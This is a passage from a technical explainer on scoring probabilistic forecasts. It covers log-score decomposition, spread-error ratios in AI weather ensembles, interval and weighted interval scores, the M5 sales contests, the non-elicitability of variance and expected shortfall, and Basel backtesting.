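Write k = MSE/σ², the factor by which the actual squared errors exceed the stated variance. Since log σ equals log RMSE − ½ log k, where RMSE is the root-mean-square error, the score becomes

log RMSE + ½ + (k − 1 − log k)/2.

The first two terms together give the best score this forecaster could reach without changing their point predictions, which requires stating a standard deviation equal to their RMSE. The last term, the match term, is the penalty for stating any other value, and it is zero when k = 1 and positive otherwise. It depends only on the ratio of the stated standard deviation to the forecaster's own RMSE, so it can be zero whether their errors are large or small. The penalty is 0.81 for stating half the RMSE and 0.32 for stating double.

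Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Forecaster A states N(0, 0.25), which has the right mean but half the right standard deviation. Forecaster B states N(2, 5). B's mean is wrong by 2, so the mean square error is 1 + 4 = 5, which equals the stated variance.

| Forecaster | RMSE | Accuracy part | Match part | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, N(0, 1) | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.56 |
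| A, N(0, 0.25) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.807 | 1.307 | 0.61 |
| B, N(2, 5) | 2.24 | 1.305 | 0 | 1.305 | 1.31 |

The total log scores of A and B are almost identical, but the split shows that A has an accurate mean and too narrow a spread, while B has a poor mean and a well-calibrated spread. The CRPS ranks A far ahead of B, partly because it gives less weight to errors in the spread than the log score does.

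Bröcker's split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty does not distinguish the two forecasters either. Each forecaster issues the same forecast every time, so both have zero resolution, and their reliability terms are nearly equal at 0.807 and 0.805. Unlike the reliability term, the match part takes B's misplaced mean as given and depends only on whether the stated spread covers the resulting errors.

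The match part is useful for diagnosis, but ranking forecasters by it would reward poor predictions. Suppose a forecaster has the right mean for these outcomes but states a standard deviation of 2, which gives a match part of 0.32. Deliberately moving the mean by √3 (about 1.73) would raise the mean square error to 4 and reduce the match part to zero, but it would worsen the total log score from 0.82 to 1.19.

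The CRPS has a corresponding formula, which *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) takes from work by Leutbecher and Haiden. If errors are normal and average zero, and s is the stated standard deviation divided by the RMSE, then

expected CRPS = (RMSE/√π) × (√(2 + 2s²) − s).

The second factor equals 1 when s = 1 and is larger otherwise, so the CRPS splits into a product instead of a sum. Using half the right standard deviation raises the CRPS by 8%, and using double raises it by 16%, so overstating the spread is penalized more than understating it by the same factor. The log score penalizes understating it more. The formula does not apply to B because its errors average 2 instead of zero.

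### When the spread varies from case to case

Most forecasters state a larger spread on some days than on others, and a good uncertainty estimate should distinguish easy days from hard ones. Replace k by K, the average of (eᵢ/σᵢ)². The average log score is then

log RMSE + ½ + (K − 1 − log K)/2 − T,

where

T = log RMSE − average of log σᵢ − ½ log K.

T measures how much the forecaster gains by varying the spread. Multiplying every σᵢ by the same number doesn't change T, so T reflects only the pattern of the spreads, while the term with K reflects their overall size. A forecaster who always states the same standard deviation has T = 0, and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

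Suppose that half of all days are calm, with normal errors of standard deviation 1 °C, and half are stormy, with errors of standard deviation 4 °C. Three forecasters issue the same correct means, so they all have an RMSE of 2.92 °C. The first knows which days are stormy and states the right spread. The second always states a spread of 2.92 °C. The third mistakes calm days for stormy ones and stormy days for calm ones.

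| Forecaster | Stated on calm days | Stated on stormy days | Match part | T | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1 °C | 4 °C | 0 | 0.38 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| Constant | 2.92 °C | 2.92 °C | 0 | 0 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| Reversed | 4 °C | 1 °C | 2.47 | −0.66 | 4.71 | 1.88 |

The informed and constant forecasters both have a perfect match part, but only the informed one tells people when to expect large errors. The reversed forecaster's negative T shows that varying the spread as they do is worse than keeping it constant. Rescaling all their spreads by the best single factor would reduce their match part to zero, but their log score would still be 2.23, well above the constant forecaster's.

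In the pressure study, K is the square of the log score's best r, or about 5.8. The ensemble's raw spread therefore had a match cost of about 1.5. Multiplying every spread by 2.41 would remove it, and multiplying by 1.55 would reduce it to about 0.27. No single multiplier changes T, so an inflation factor can't make the spread a better guide to which days are hard to forecast.

Comparing T between forecasters with different point predictions requires care, because a higher T can reflect a point prediction whose errors vary in size more predictably. If one forecaster's errors are equally large every day, their best possible T is zero. Another forecaster who makes larger errors on stormy days can raise T by varying the spread.

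### The spread–error ratio

Meteorologists commonly use a simpler check, the ratio of the ensemble's spread to the RMSE of the ensemble mean. In the pressure study it is 2.13/3.30, or 0.65. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) explains that in a perfect ensemble the truth behaves like one more member, so the ensemble mean should on average be as far from the truth as from a randomly chosen member, which makes the ratio 1. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is too narrow for its errors (underdispersive), and a ratio above 1 means it is too wide (overdispersive).

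The mean of a small ensemble has sampling error, and *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the ratio by √((M + 1)/M) for an ensemble of M members. With five members this factor is 1.10, which would raise the pressure ensemble's ratio to about 0.71. The ensemble's small size therefore explains only a modest part of its apparent overconfidence.

The same paper describes a ratio of 1 as necessary but not sufficient for good calibration. For example, all three temperature forecasters, including the reversed one, have a ratio of exactly 1, because the ratio averages the stated variances over all days and ignores their order. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) adds that a biased forecast can also affect the ratio. Forecaster B above has a ratio of 1 even though its mean is wrong every time.

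Developers of AI weather models also use the ratio. HRRRCast is an experimental system from the US weather agency NOAA that forecasts storms over the United States. Its ensemble comes from a diffusion model, which generates forecasts by removing random noise step by step. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares this ensemble with one from a model trained to minimise the CRPS. The diffusion ensemble's spread was consistently too small, while the other ensemble had a ratio closer to 1 for most quantities. Both were too narrow for rainfall and for radar reflectivity, which indicates storm strength. The developers still see advantages in the diffusion model because it produces sharper and more coherent storms.

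The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has the opposite problem with AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts that it put into regular operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Its developers trained it on a version of the CRPS. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compared the model with the centre's physics-based ensemble on forecasts from February to September 2024. The AI model had a lower CRPS for most upper-air quantities, often by 5 to 20%. But outside the tropics its spread exceeded its error for a range of quantities. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard indicator of large-scale weather, its spread matched its errors less well than the physics-based ensemble's did, but its total score was better because its errors were smaller.

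Lang and colleagues suspect the starting conditions are the cause. Both ensembles begin from the same set of slightly altered atmospheric states, and ECMWF sized those alterations to suit the errors of the physics-based model. The AI model makes smaller errors, so it probably doesn't need alterations that large. First tests with different alterations improved the match between spread and error, but ECMWF still lists overdispersion among the known issues of AIFS ENS.

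## Prediction intervals: coverage, width and the interval score

Many forecasters state an interval instead of a full distribution, because two numbers are easier to produce and read. A central 90% prediction interval runs from the forecaster's 5% quantile to their 95% quantile, so they give the outcome a 5% chance of falling below the interval and a 5% chance of falling above it. In general, a central interval with probability 1 − α leaves a probability of α/2 at each end.

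Evaluators usually check an interval forecaster's coverage and width. Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the stated intervals, is a check on calibration, and width, the distance between the endpoints, measures sharpness. A temperature forecaster can easily do well on either one alone without giving much information about the weather. Someone who states −60 to 60 °C on nine days out of ten and a single value on the tenth has 90% coverage. Someone who always states a single value has a width of zero.

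### The interval score

The interval score combines coverage and width in one penalty. (Some machine-learning researchers combine them differently, in a coverage-width criterion.) For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y misses the interval),

where the distance is zero if y lies inside. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance costs 20. Suppose one forecaster states the interval 10 to 20, another states 5 to 25, and the outcome is 23. The first pays 10 for width and 20 × 3 = 60 for missing by 3, a total of 70. The second pays only 20 for width. If the outcome had been 15, they would have paid 10 and 20.

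Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). They also mention that Hamill and Wilks, who used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995, saw no obvious way to game it. There is none, because the score is proper. Garrabrant (2018), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, explains the 90% case for a general audience, and a reader's comment there sketches a proof. Raising the upper endpoint slightly increases the width penalty by that amount, but reduces the penalty for a miss by 20 times as much whenever the outcome lies above the interval. As with the quantile scores, the best endpoints are therefore the forecaster's true 5% and 95% quantiles. A forecaster whose intervals cover 90% of outcomes but miss only on the high side doesn't get the best score.

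The interval score has no point prediction in its formula, so it might seem to judge an uncertainty estimate by itself. But the endpoints also state a location. If c is the middle of the interval and h is half its width, the score becomes

2h + (2/α) × max(0, |y − c| − h).

The evaluator needs c to know whether the outcome missed.

If the centre is fixed, however, the expected score is lowest at the width that makes the total chance of a miss equal to α. The best 90% interval around any given centre is therefore the one that contains the outcome 90% of the time. The table uses the earlier temperature example, in which the true distribution is normal with mean 25 °C and standard deviation 3 °C.

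| Centre | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 9.9 °C | 90% | 12.4 |
| 23 °C | 9.9 °C | 83% | 15.3 |
| 23 °C | 11.8 °C | 90% | 14.6 |

A forecaster who must centre the interval on 23 °C gets the best score by widening it until coverage is 90% again. This lowers the score from 15.3 to 14.6, which is still 2.2 worse than the honest forecast because the centre is misplaced. Coverage is 90% in both the first and last rows, so it would not show the misplaced centre.

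The score is also in the unit of the outcome, so intervals for large quantities tend to get higher, meaning worse, scores. For positive quantities, Garrabrant recommends first taking logarithms of the endpoints and the outcome. Intervals of 10 to 20 and 100 to 200 then have the same width. The score remains proper because taking logarithms preserves order, so the quantiles of the outcome become the quantiles of its logarithm.

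People learning to state intervals can find such scores confusing. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes the design of an online app that scores each answer immediately. In tests, users expected positive points whenever the truth fell inside their interval and about zero if it fell just outside. The interval score penalizes width even when the interval contains the truth. Greenberg is willing to give up propriety when it conflicts with properties that make training easier. This may be reasonable for practice, but an improper score is a poor basis for ranking forecasters.

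### Narrow intervals at the wrong times

Gneiting and Raftery showed why an evaluator should not simply choose the narrowest intervals with the right coverage. They simulated a process in which the next value depends on the current value X as follows:

next value = ½X + ½Xε + ε,

where ε is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. Given X, the next value is normal with mean ½X and standard deviation |1 + ½X|. After a value of 0 the standard deviation is 1, and after a value of 6 it is 4, so the process alternates between calm and volatile periods.

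They compared three methods for stating 95% intervals, using 100,000 intervals each:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The constant interval is an interval version of the climatological forecast. It is too wide in calm periods and too narrow in volatile ones, and it has the worst score.

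The narrowest method has correct coverage, and its intervals are on average 5% narrower than those from the true quantiles, but its score is 11% worse. It keeps the average width down by including only values whose probability density is above a fixed threshold of about 0.054. In a calm period the density is concentrated, so widening the interval slightly captures a lot of probability. In a volatile period the density is spread thinly, and most values fall below the threshold. If the standard deviation reaches 7.36, even the peak of the bell curve is no higher than the threshold, and the interval shrinks to a point. Gneiting and Raftery call this forecast "misguided" because its intervals collapse when the variance is highest.

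The next table shows what happens at different standard deviations, calculated from the formulas for the two methods. (The scores in the previous table appear to be twice what the interval score formula gives, since true 95% intervals with an average width of 4.00 should have an average score of 4.77. Doubling doesn't affect the ranking, and the scores below are not doubled.)

| Standard deviation | Width, true quantiles | Width, narrowest method | Coverage, narrowest method | Expected score, true quantiles | Expected score, narrowest method |
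|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 98% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 89% | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 8.8 | 73% | 18.7 | 30.6 |
| 7.36 | 28.9 | 0 | 0% | 34.4 | 235 |

The narrowest method covers more than 95% of outcomes in calm periods and far fewer in volatile ones, and these errors cancel in the overall coverage. The same cancellation helped the forecaster who was sharper than the ideal one in the previous simulations. The interval score does reveal the errors, because misses in volatile periods tend to be large and the penalty grows with the distance between the outcome and the interval.

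In 1999, Paul Kabaila called for a rigorous way to choose intervals for processes of this kind and proposed a criterion based on coverage given the current state. Gneiting and Raftery consider a proper score simpler and more general.

### The weighted interval score for epidemics

In 2020, many research teams sent forecasts of COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the source for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's forecasting page. The Hub asked for a median and eleven central intervals, with probabilities of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, plus 95% and 98%. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how to score such forecasts.

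The log score was unsuitable because it needs a density, and quantiles do not provide one. An analyst could guess the density between two quantiles, but would need strong assumptions about outcomes beyond the 98% interval. With more than 50 states and territories to forecast, even a perfectly calibrated team would have about one outcome outside that interval every week, and these rare outcomes usually have a strong effect on an average log score. Organisers of an earlier influenza challenge had limited this effect by truncating the log score at −10, but truncation makes the score improper.

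The weighted interval score (WIS) is an average of interval scores. For a median m and K intervals,

WIS = [ ½ |y − m| + sum of (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k) ] / (K + ½).

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ in the interval score, so missing any interval by one unit adds 1 to the sum, whatever the interval's probability. Each unit of width adds αₖ/2, which is 0.45 for a 10% interval and 0.01 for a 98% interval. With these weights and many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS is approximately the CRPS. It also equals twice the average quantile score over all the stated quantiles, so it is proper.

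Bracher and colleagues split the score into dispersion, which is the weighted sum of the interval widths, and penalties for outcomes above the intervals (underprediction) and below them (overprediction). The median's error counts toward whichever penalty applies. A team can see from the split why it scored badly. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting from wastewater, still uses the WIS with this split and describes it as the field's de facto standard.

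The split does not fully separate uncertainty from location, because only the dispersion part depends on a single feature of the forecast. The following table shows three forecasts, each with a median, a 50% interval and a 90% interval. The outcome is 23, so there is no overprediction penalty.

| Forecast | Median | 50% interval | 90% interval | Dispersion | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
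| Original | 15 | 12 to 18 | 10 to 20 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Moved up by 5 | 20 | 17 to 23 | 15 to 25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Twice as wide | 15 | 9 to 21 | 5 to 25 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Dispersion measures only the width of the intervals, so it doesn't change when the forecast shifts. But it can't judge an uncertainty estimate by itself, because it is best when the forecaster claims certainty. The underprediction penalty depends on the outcome, and the forecaster can reduce it by moving the intervals up or widening them. A high penalty therefore indicates that outcomes lay above the intervals, but not whether the centre was too low or the intervals were too narrow.

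Even a perfect forecaster incurs penalties, because outcomes should regularly fall outside the narrower intervals. If a forecaster states the correct normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the intervals are numerous and evenly spaced, the expected WIS is 0.56σ, of which about 0.23σ is dispersion and 0.33σ is penalties for misses. A large imbalance between overprediction and underprediction penalties over many independent forecasts does suggest bias.

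Bracher and colleagues applied this split to forecasts from the 2016/2017 season of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's influenza challenge. They converted the one-week-ahead forecasts of two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, to the Hub's format and scored them. KCDE had an average WIS of 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA 0.35. The two models' intervals were about equally wide, so the difference came from SARIMA's larger penalties for misses.

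Coverage would instead have favoured SARIMA, whose 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, while KCDE's contained all of them. Both models overstated their uncertainty, KCDE more so, but KCDE's intervals lay closer to the outcomes. An evaluator who wanted to know only which model estimated its own uncertainty better would probably choose SARIMA, even though KCDE gave the better forecasts.

The WIS can also give a better score to a forecast centred nearer the outcome than to a wider one that gave the outcome a higher probability. Bracher and colleagues compare forecast F, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190, far above both forecasts. The log score is slightly better for F (9.37 against 9.69) because F is wider and gave 190 a higher probability. The WIS is better for G (87.8 against 103.9) because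 G's quantiles are closer to 190. If the forecasts were for hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Bracher and colleagues therefore think G was arguably more useful, but add that the log score may be the better choice if a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

The same difference appeared in a comparison of 26 models from the influenza challenge. Two models centred their forecasts accurately but were too sharp, with tails that were too light. They did comparatively well on the WIS and exceptionally poorly on the log score. The same three models were best under every score.

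The Hub's evaluators planned to score point forecasts by absolute error, which equals the WIS of a forecaster who puts all the probability on one value. Dividing a team's average WIS by the average absolute error of its median shows how much it gained by stating its uncertainty. For a correct normal forecast, the ratio is 0.71. The ratio doesn't grade the uncertainty estimate apart from the median, because a team can lower it by making its median worse, just as a forecaster can improve the match part of the log score. If a team states the right median but a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its ratio is 0.82 with a full predictive distribution. Moving the median by 1.73 would lower the ratio to 0.66 but worsen the WIS from 0.66 to 1.17.

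### Two contests on the same sales data

The M5 competition ran separate contests for point forecasts and uncertainty forecasts on the same data, so it provides a large real-world test of how much performance on the two can differ. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues held it from March to June 2020. Participants forecast the daily unit sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten US stores, 28 days ahead. The 42,840 series ranged from sales of a single product in a single store to total sales across all stores.

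Entrants in the accuracy contest forecast one value per day. For each series, the organisers divided the mean squared error over the 28 days by the mean squared day-to-day change in past sales, and took the square root. They averaged the results, giving more weight to series with higher dollar sales. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain that they chose squared error because many products sell nothing on most days. Absolute error would have favoured forecasts close to zero, while the aim was to predict average sales.

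The uncertainty contest asked for forecasts of nine quantiles of the same sales figures, which give the median and the 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). The organisers calculated the quantile score for each quantile and day, averaged it over the 28 days, and divided by the average absolute day-to-day change in past sales. They then averaged over the nine quantiles and weighted the series as in the accuracy contest. Bracher and colleagues note that the result is a scaled version of the WIS.

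The uncertainty contest therefore scored whole forecasts, including their location. A team with poor medians would also have had poorly placed intervals, and both would have worsened its score. The two contests also rewarded different central values. If a product sells one unit on 32% of days and none on the rest, the best forecast in the accuracy contest is the mean, 0.32, while the best median in the uncertainty contest is 0.

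The prize lists suggest little overlap between the two contests' winners, as no name appears in the top three of both on the University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page. But the methods were often similar. *Forecasting with trees*, by Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, reports that tree-based machine learning, which combines many simple decision trees, dominated the top ranks of both. Another approach also did well in the uncertainty contest. Minimize Regret's *Approach to Estimate Uncertainty Distributions of Walmart Sales* (2021) describes a statistical model that simulated many possible sales paths. It ranked sixth of 909 submissions overall and first for individual products in individual stores.

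The team from the Greek company Nodalpoint came third in the uncertainty contest and 21st of 5,507 teams in the accuracy contest. Its forecasts in the accuracy contest were 17.0% more accurate than the best standard benchmark, against 22.4% for the winner. Its rank of 21st makes its point predictions look worse than they were. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023) reports that multiplying them all by 0.97 would have put the team first in that contest.

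Nasios and Vogklis used their best point prediction as the median of their uncertainty forecast and multiplied it by fixed factors to get the other quantiles. They chose the factors that gave the best uncertainty score on the last 28 days of known sales, and applied the same factors to every series at the same level of aggregation. For total sales, the 95% interval ran from 0.922 to 1.078 times the median. For a single product in a single store, the factors were 0.055 and 3.548. At the two finest levels, they then mixed in quantiles from each product's own recent sales.

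They describe their point and probabilistic results as highly correlated, and expect better point predictions to lead to better probabilistic forecasts. Combining several models moved them up almost 90 places in the uncertainty contest, and corrections at the finest levels then moved them into a prize-winning place. The corrections improved the uncertainty estimates more directly, while much of the earlier gain probably came from better medians. The contest's score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement. To compare only the uncertainty estimates, organisers could have given every team the same medians and asked for the other eight quantiles, much as Gneiting and Raftery kept the ensemble means fixed in the pressure study.

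## Variance, expected shortfall and second-order uncertainty: what single outcomes cannot score

Even if the M5 organisers had given every team the same medians, a point prediction would still have entered the score. A more literal way to judge uncertainty separately is to score a stated variance against the outcome alone, with no point prediction. No penalty of this kind can reward the true variance, and the proof is short.

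### Why no score can single out the variance

A scoring function S(x, y) gives the penalty for stating the value x when the outcome is y. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, call S strictly consistent for a summary of a distribution, such as the mean, if the summary's true value has a lower expected penalty than any other value for every distribution in a class fixed beforehand. A summary is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. Brehmer (2017) points out in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that the expected penalty for other values must be strictly higher, because otherwise a constant penalty would qualify for any summary.

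The mean is elicitable. If outcomes have mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error of stating x is σ² + (x − μ)², which is lowest only at x = μ. Brehmer shows that a modified scoring function elicits the mean even when the variance is infinite.

The variance is different because no scoring function S(v, y) is strictly consistent for it. Suppose one were. The normal distributions N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) both have variance 1, so stating 1 would have a lower expected penalty than stating 5 under both. Now let a fair coin decide which distribution supplies the outcome. The expected penalty for any statement is then the average of its expected penalties under the two distributions, so stating 1 still does better than stating 5. But the variance of the outcome is now 1 + 2² = 5, so strict consistency requires stating 5 to do better, which is a contradiction.

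The same problem arises with normal distributions. In the simulation with four forecasters, the outcome followed N(μ, 1) in each round but N(0, 2) over all rounds together, because μ varied. A strictly consistent score for variance would have to favour a stated variance of 1 in every round, and therefore also on average over all rounds. But it would also have to favour 2 for N(0, 2), so no such score can exist.

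The argument works for any summary that two distributions share but their mixture does not. Kent Osband stated the general condition in 1985. If a summary is elicitable, its level sets are convex, which means that whenever two distributions have the same value of the summary, every mixture of them has that value too. Quantiles meet the condition. If two distributions each put a quarter of their probability below 10 °C, so does any mixture of them. Measures of spread do not meet it:

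| Measure of spread | N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), each | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2.24 |
| Interquartile range | 1.35 | 4.00 |
| Average distance from the mean | 0.80 | 2.02 |
| Width of central 90% interval | 3.29 | 6.56 |

No other sensible measure of spread is elicitable either. Shifting a distribution doesn't spread it out, so any such measure gives N(μ, 1) the same value for every μ. If the measure were elicitable, every mixture of these distributions would also have that value. N(0, 2) is such a mixture, so the measure would have to give it the same value as N(0, 1), even though its variance is twice as large.

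Convex level sets are necessary for a property to be elicitable, but not always sufficient. If two densities peak at the same point, so does their mixture, yet Claudio Heinrich showed in 2013 that the mode is not elicitable.

### Scoring the spread together with a location

Osband also found that a summary that isn't elicitable can belong to a pair that is. The mean of y and the mean of y² are both elicitable by squared error, and together they determine the variance. If a forecaster states a mean m and a variance v, the penalty

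(m − y)² + (m² + v − y²)²

is lowest in expectation only when both are right. The Dawid-Sebastiani score, (y − m)²/v + log v, does the same job without depending on where the temperature scale has its zero.

If everyone knows the mean μ, the variance becomes elicitable on its own. The variance is the expected value of (y − μ)², so a forecaster who reports a variance v minimizes the expected penalty (v − (y − μ)²)² by reporting the variance they believe. This doesn't contradict the proof above, because N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) can't both have the known mean.

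If the evaluator uses a wrong value m for the mean, the same penalty is lowest at

v = σ² + (μ − m)²,

the variance plus the squared bias, just as under the log score in the sea-level pressure section. A score of this kind thus rewards forecasters for knowing how large the errors around m will be.

The variance is the entropy of squared error. Mixing distributions with different means raises it, because no single point prediction suits both. The same reasoning yields a recipe for joint scores. Let L(m, y) be a penalty for the point prediction m whose lowest expected value is positive, and ask the forecaster to state that lowest value as well, as v. Then use

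L(m, y)/v + log v.

For a given m, the expected score is lowest when v equals the expected penalty of m, and its value is then 1 plus the logarithm of that expected penalty. The best m is therefore the one with the lowest expected penalty. When the penalty is squared error, this score is the Dawid-Sebastiani score.

For the interquartile range, the forecaster can state both quartiles and the evaluator can add their quantile scores. Fissler and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, every strictly consistent score for several quantiles is a sum of one score for each quantile. A strictly consistent score for an interval's endpoints therefore cannot assess its width separately from the endpoints. The interval score, written earlier as a width plus a penalty for misses, is also a sum of one score for each endpoint.

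### Expected shortfall and the Basel rules

Banks face the same problem when they report the risk of large trading losses. Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the loss distribution. At the 97.5% level, losses exceed it on 2.5% of days. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on those days. If daily losses are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of €1 million, the VaR is €1.96 million and the ES is €2.34 million.

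The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose standards national regulators turn into rules for banks, used to base capital requirements for market risk on VaR and now bases them on ES. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) gives two reasons for the change. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are, and it lacks coherence, which requires, among other things, that the risk of two portfolios combined never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

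A small example shows both faults. A loan loses €100 on 2% of days and nothing on the rest. Its 97.5% VaR is zero, and would still be zero if the loss were €1,000. Two such loans with independent losses have a combined VaR of €100, because at least one of them loses money on almost 4% of days. The ES of one loan is €80, since its worst 2.5% of days include the 2% with a loss of €100. The ES of both together is about €102, well below the €160 sum of their separate ES values.

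ES, however, is not elicitable. A portfolio that loses exactly €80 every day also has an ES of €80. If a coin toss decides each day whether the bank holds this portfolio or the loan, the bank loses €100 on 1% of days and €80 on half of them. Its worst 2.5% of days consist of 1% with a loss of €100 and 1.5% with a loss of €80, so its ES is €88. If ES were elicitable, a mixture of two portfolios that each have an ES of €80 would also have an ES of €80.

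Fissler and Ziegel proved that the pair of VaR and ES is elicitable under mild conditions. This refuted a conjecture by Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash that a summary could join an elicitable group only if the group could be rewritten as individually elicitable summaries, as the mean and variance can. The recipe for joint scores gives a simple example. For a stated VaR of q and a loss of y, take

L(q, y) = q + max(0, y − q)/0.025.

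The expected value of L is lowest when q is the true VaR. That minimum is the ES, which equals the VaR plus the average excess over it on the worst 2.5% of days. So if the bank also states an ES of e, and the true ES is positive, L(q, y)/e + log e is a strictly consistent score for VaR and ES together.

A mistake in the VaR affects this score much as a mistake in the mean affects a score for the variance. If the bank with normal losses wrongly states a VaR of €1.5 million, its expected score is lowest when it states an ES of €2.67 million, although the true ES is €2.34 million. So the score can rank banks by the quality of both figures together, but not by the quality of ES alone.

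One alternative is to replace ES. Brehmer mentions the expectile, a value that minimises a squared error with different weights for shortfalls and excesses. Expectiles at suitable levels are both coherent and elicitable. Unlike most of this literature, *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (Ince, Moresco and colleagues, 2025) starts from a family of scoring functions and derives risk measures from it, so every resulting measure is elicitable.

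### The dispute over backtesting

A backtest compares a bank's risk figures with the losses that followed. The Basel Committee's 2019 standard bases capital requirements on ES at the 97.5% level, but its backtests count exceptions, the days when losses exceeded VaR. The test for the whole bank uses VaR at the 99% level over the last twelve months, about 250 trading days, in which a correct model should have two or three exceptions. Five or more raise the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more raise it by the maximum amount. Trading desks lose permission to use their own model after more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. Because these tests only count exceptions, a bank could report VaR correctly at both levels and still understate the average loss beyond it.

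After Gneiting showed that ES is not elicitable, some people in the industry concluded that nobody could backtest it. In 2014 the trade magazine *Risk* ran Laurie Carver's article "Back-testing expected shortfall: mission possible?" Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in the same magazine that elicitability matters for choosing between models, not for checking one model. The Basel count of exceptions, for instance, does not rely on VaR having a strictly consistent score. Acerbi and Székely proposed several tests for ES, which use the bank's predictive distribution to work out how large losses could be by chance.

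Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting responded with *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015), which distinguishes traditional from comparative backtests. A traditional backtest checks whether the bank's own figures are adequate, and it needs no joint score. A comparative backtest does need one, because the regulator scores the bank's VaR and ES alongside those of a standard model and passes the bank if its figures score significantly better.

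This settled the question of principle but left a practical one. *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* notes that most proposed tests for ES really test a closely related quantity, and need information that banks don't have to report to regulators. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that use little more than the ES figures:

- *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2017) adds the stated ES to each day's profit or loss, then counts how many of the worst results it takes before their total stops being negative. Too high a count suggests that the bank held too little capital.
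- *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* fits a line that predicts ES from the bank's own ES forecasts. If these are correct, the line has an intercept of zero and a slope of one. Fitting the line also requires an equation for VaR, which may be wrong if more than the volatility of returns changes over time.

*On E-Backtesting* (2026) describes the remaining weaknesses of such tests. Many rely on restrictive assumptions, work only for a number of days fixed in advance, or control false alarms only in very long records. Qiuqi Wang, Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel designed a method without these weaknesses, called e-backtesting. Each day, the regulator calculates

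E = max(0, y − q) / (0.025 × (e − q)).

If the bank's VaR is right and its ES is not too low, E averages at most 1. The regulator bets 1% of its imaginary wealth against the bank's figures each day, so a day without an exception multiplies that wealth by 0.99. For the bank with normal losses, a loss of €3 million gives E = 110 and multiplies the wealth by about 2.1. If the figures are adequate, the chance that the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, however long the regulator watches, so reaching that level is strong evidence against the bank's figures.

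The formula for E still contains the VaR, but *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes the need for banks to report it by allowing for the values it could have. The regulator's wealth then grows more slowly when the reported ES is too low, but the method was still useful for detecting understated ES in simulations and on daily returns of the NASDAQ index. A regulator can therefore test an ES figure without a VaR figure, under assumptions about how losses behave over time. Ranking two banks' ES figures with a score still requires their VaR figures too.

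### Beliefs about probabilities

Some forecasters want to express how unsure they are of a probability, as well as the probability itself. Suppose two forecasters both say that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50%. One is sure of that figure, while the other believes that the chance is either 10% or 90% and has no idea which. The second forecaster's belief is a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over probabilities. Machine-learning researchers call the randomness of the weather aleatoric uncertainty and the forecaster's ignorance of its probabilities epistemic uncertainty. Several groups have trained neural networks to output second-order distributions directly, hoping that these would show the networks' epistemic uncertainty.

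Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any penalty could make a learner do this honestly. Let L(R, y) be the penalty for stating the second-order distribution R when the outcome is y. They define the expected penalty for a learner who believes Q by drawing a probability distribution p from Q, and then drawing the outcome from p:

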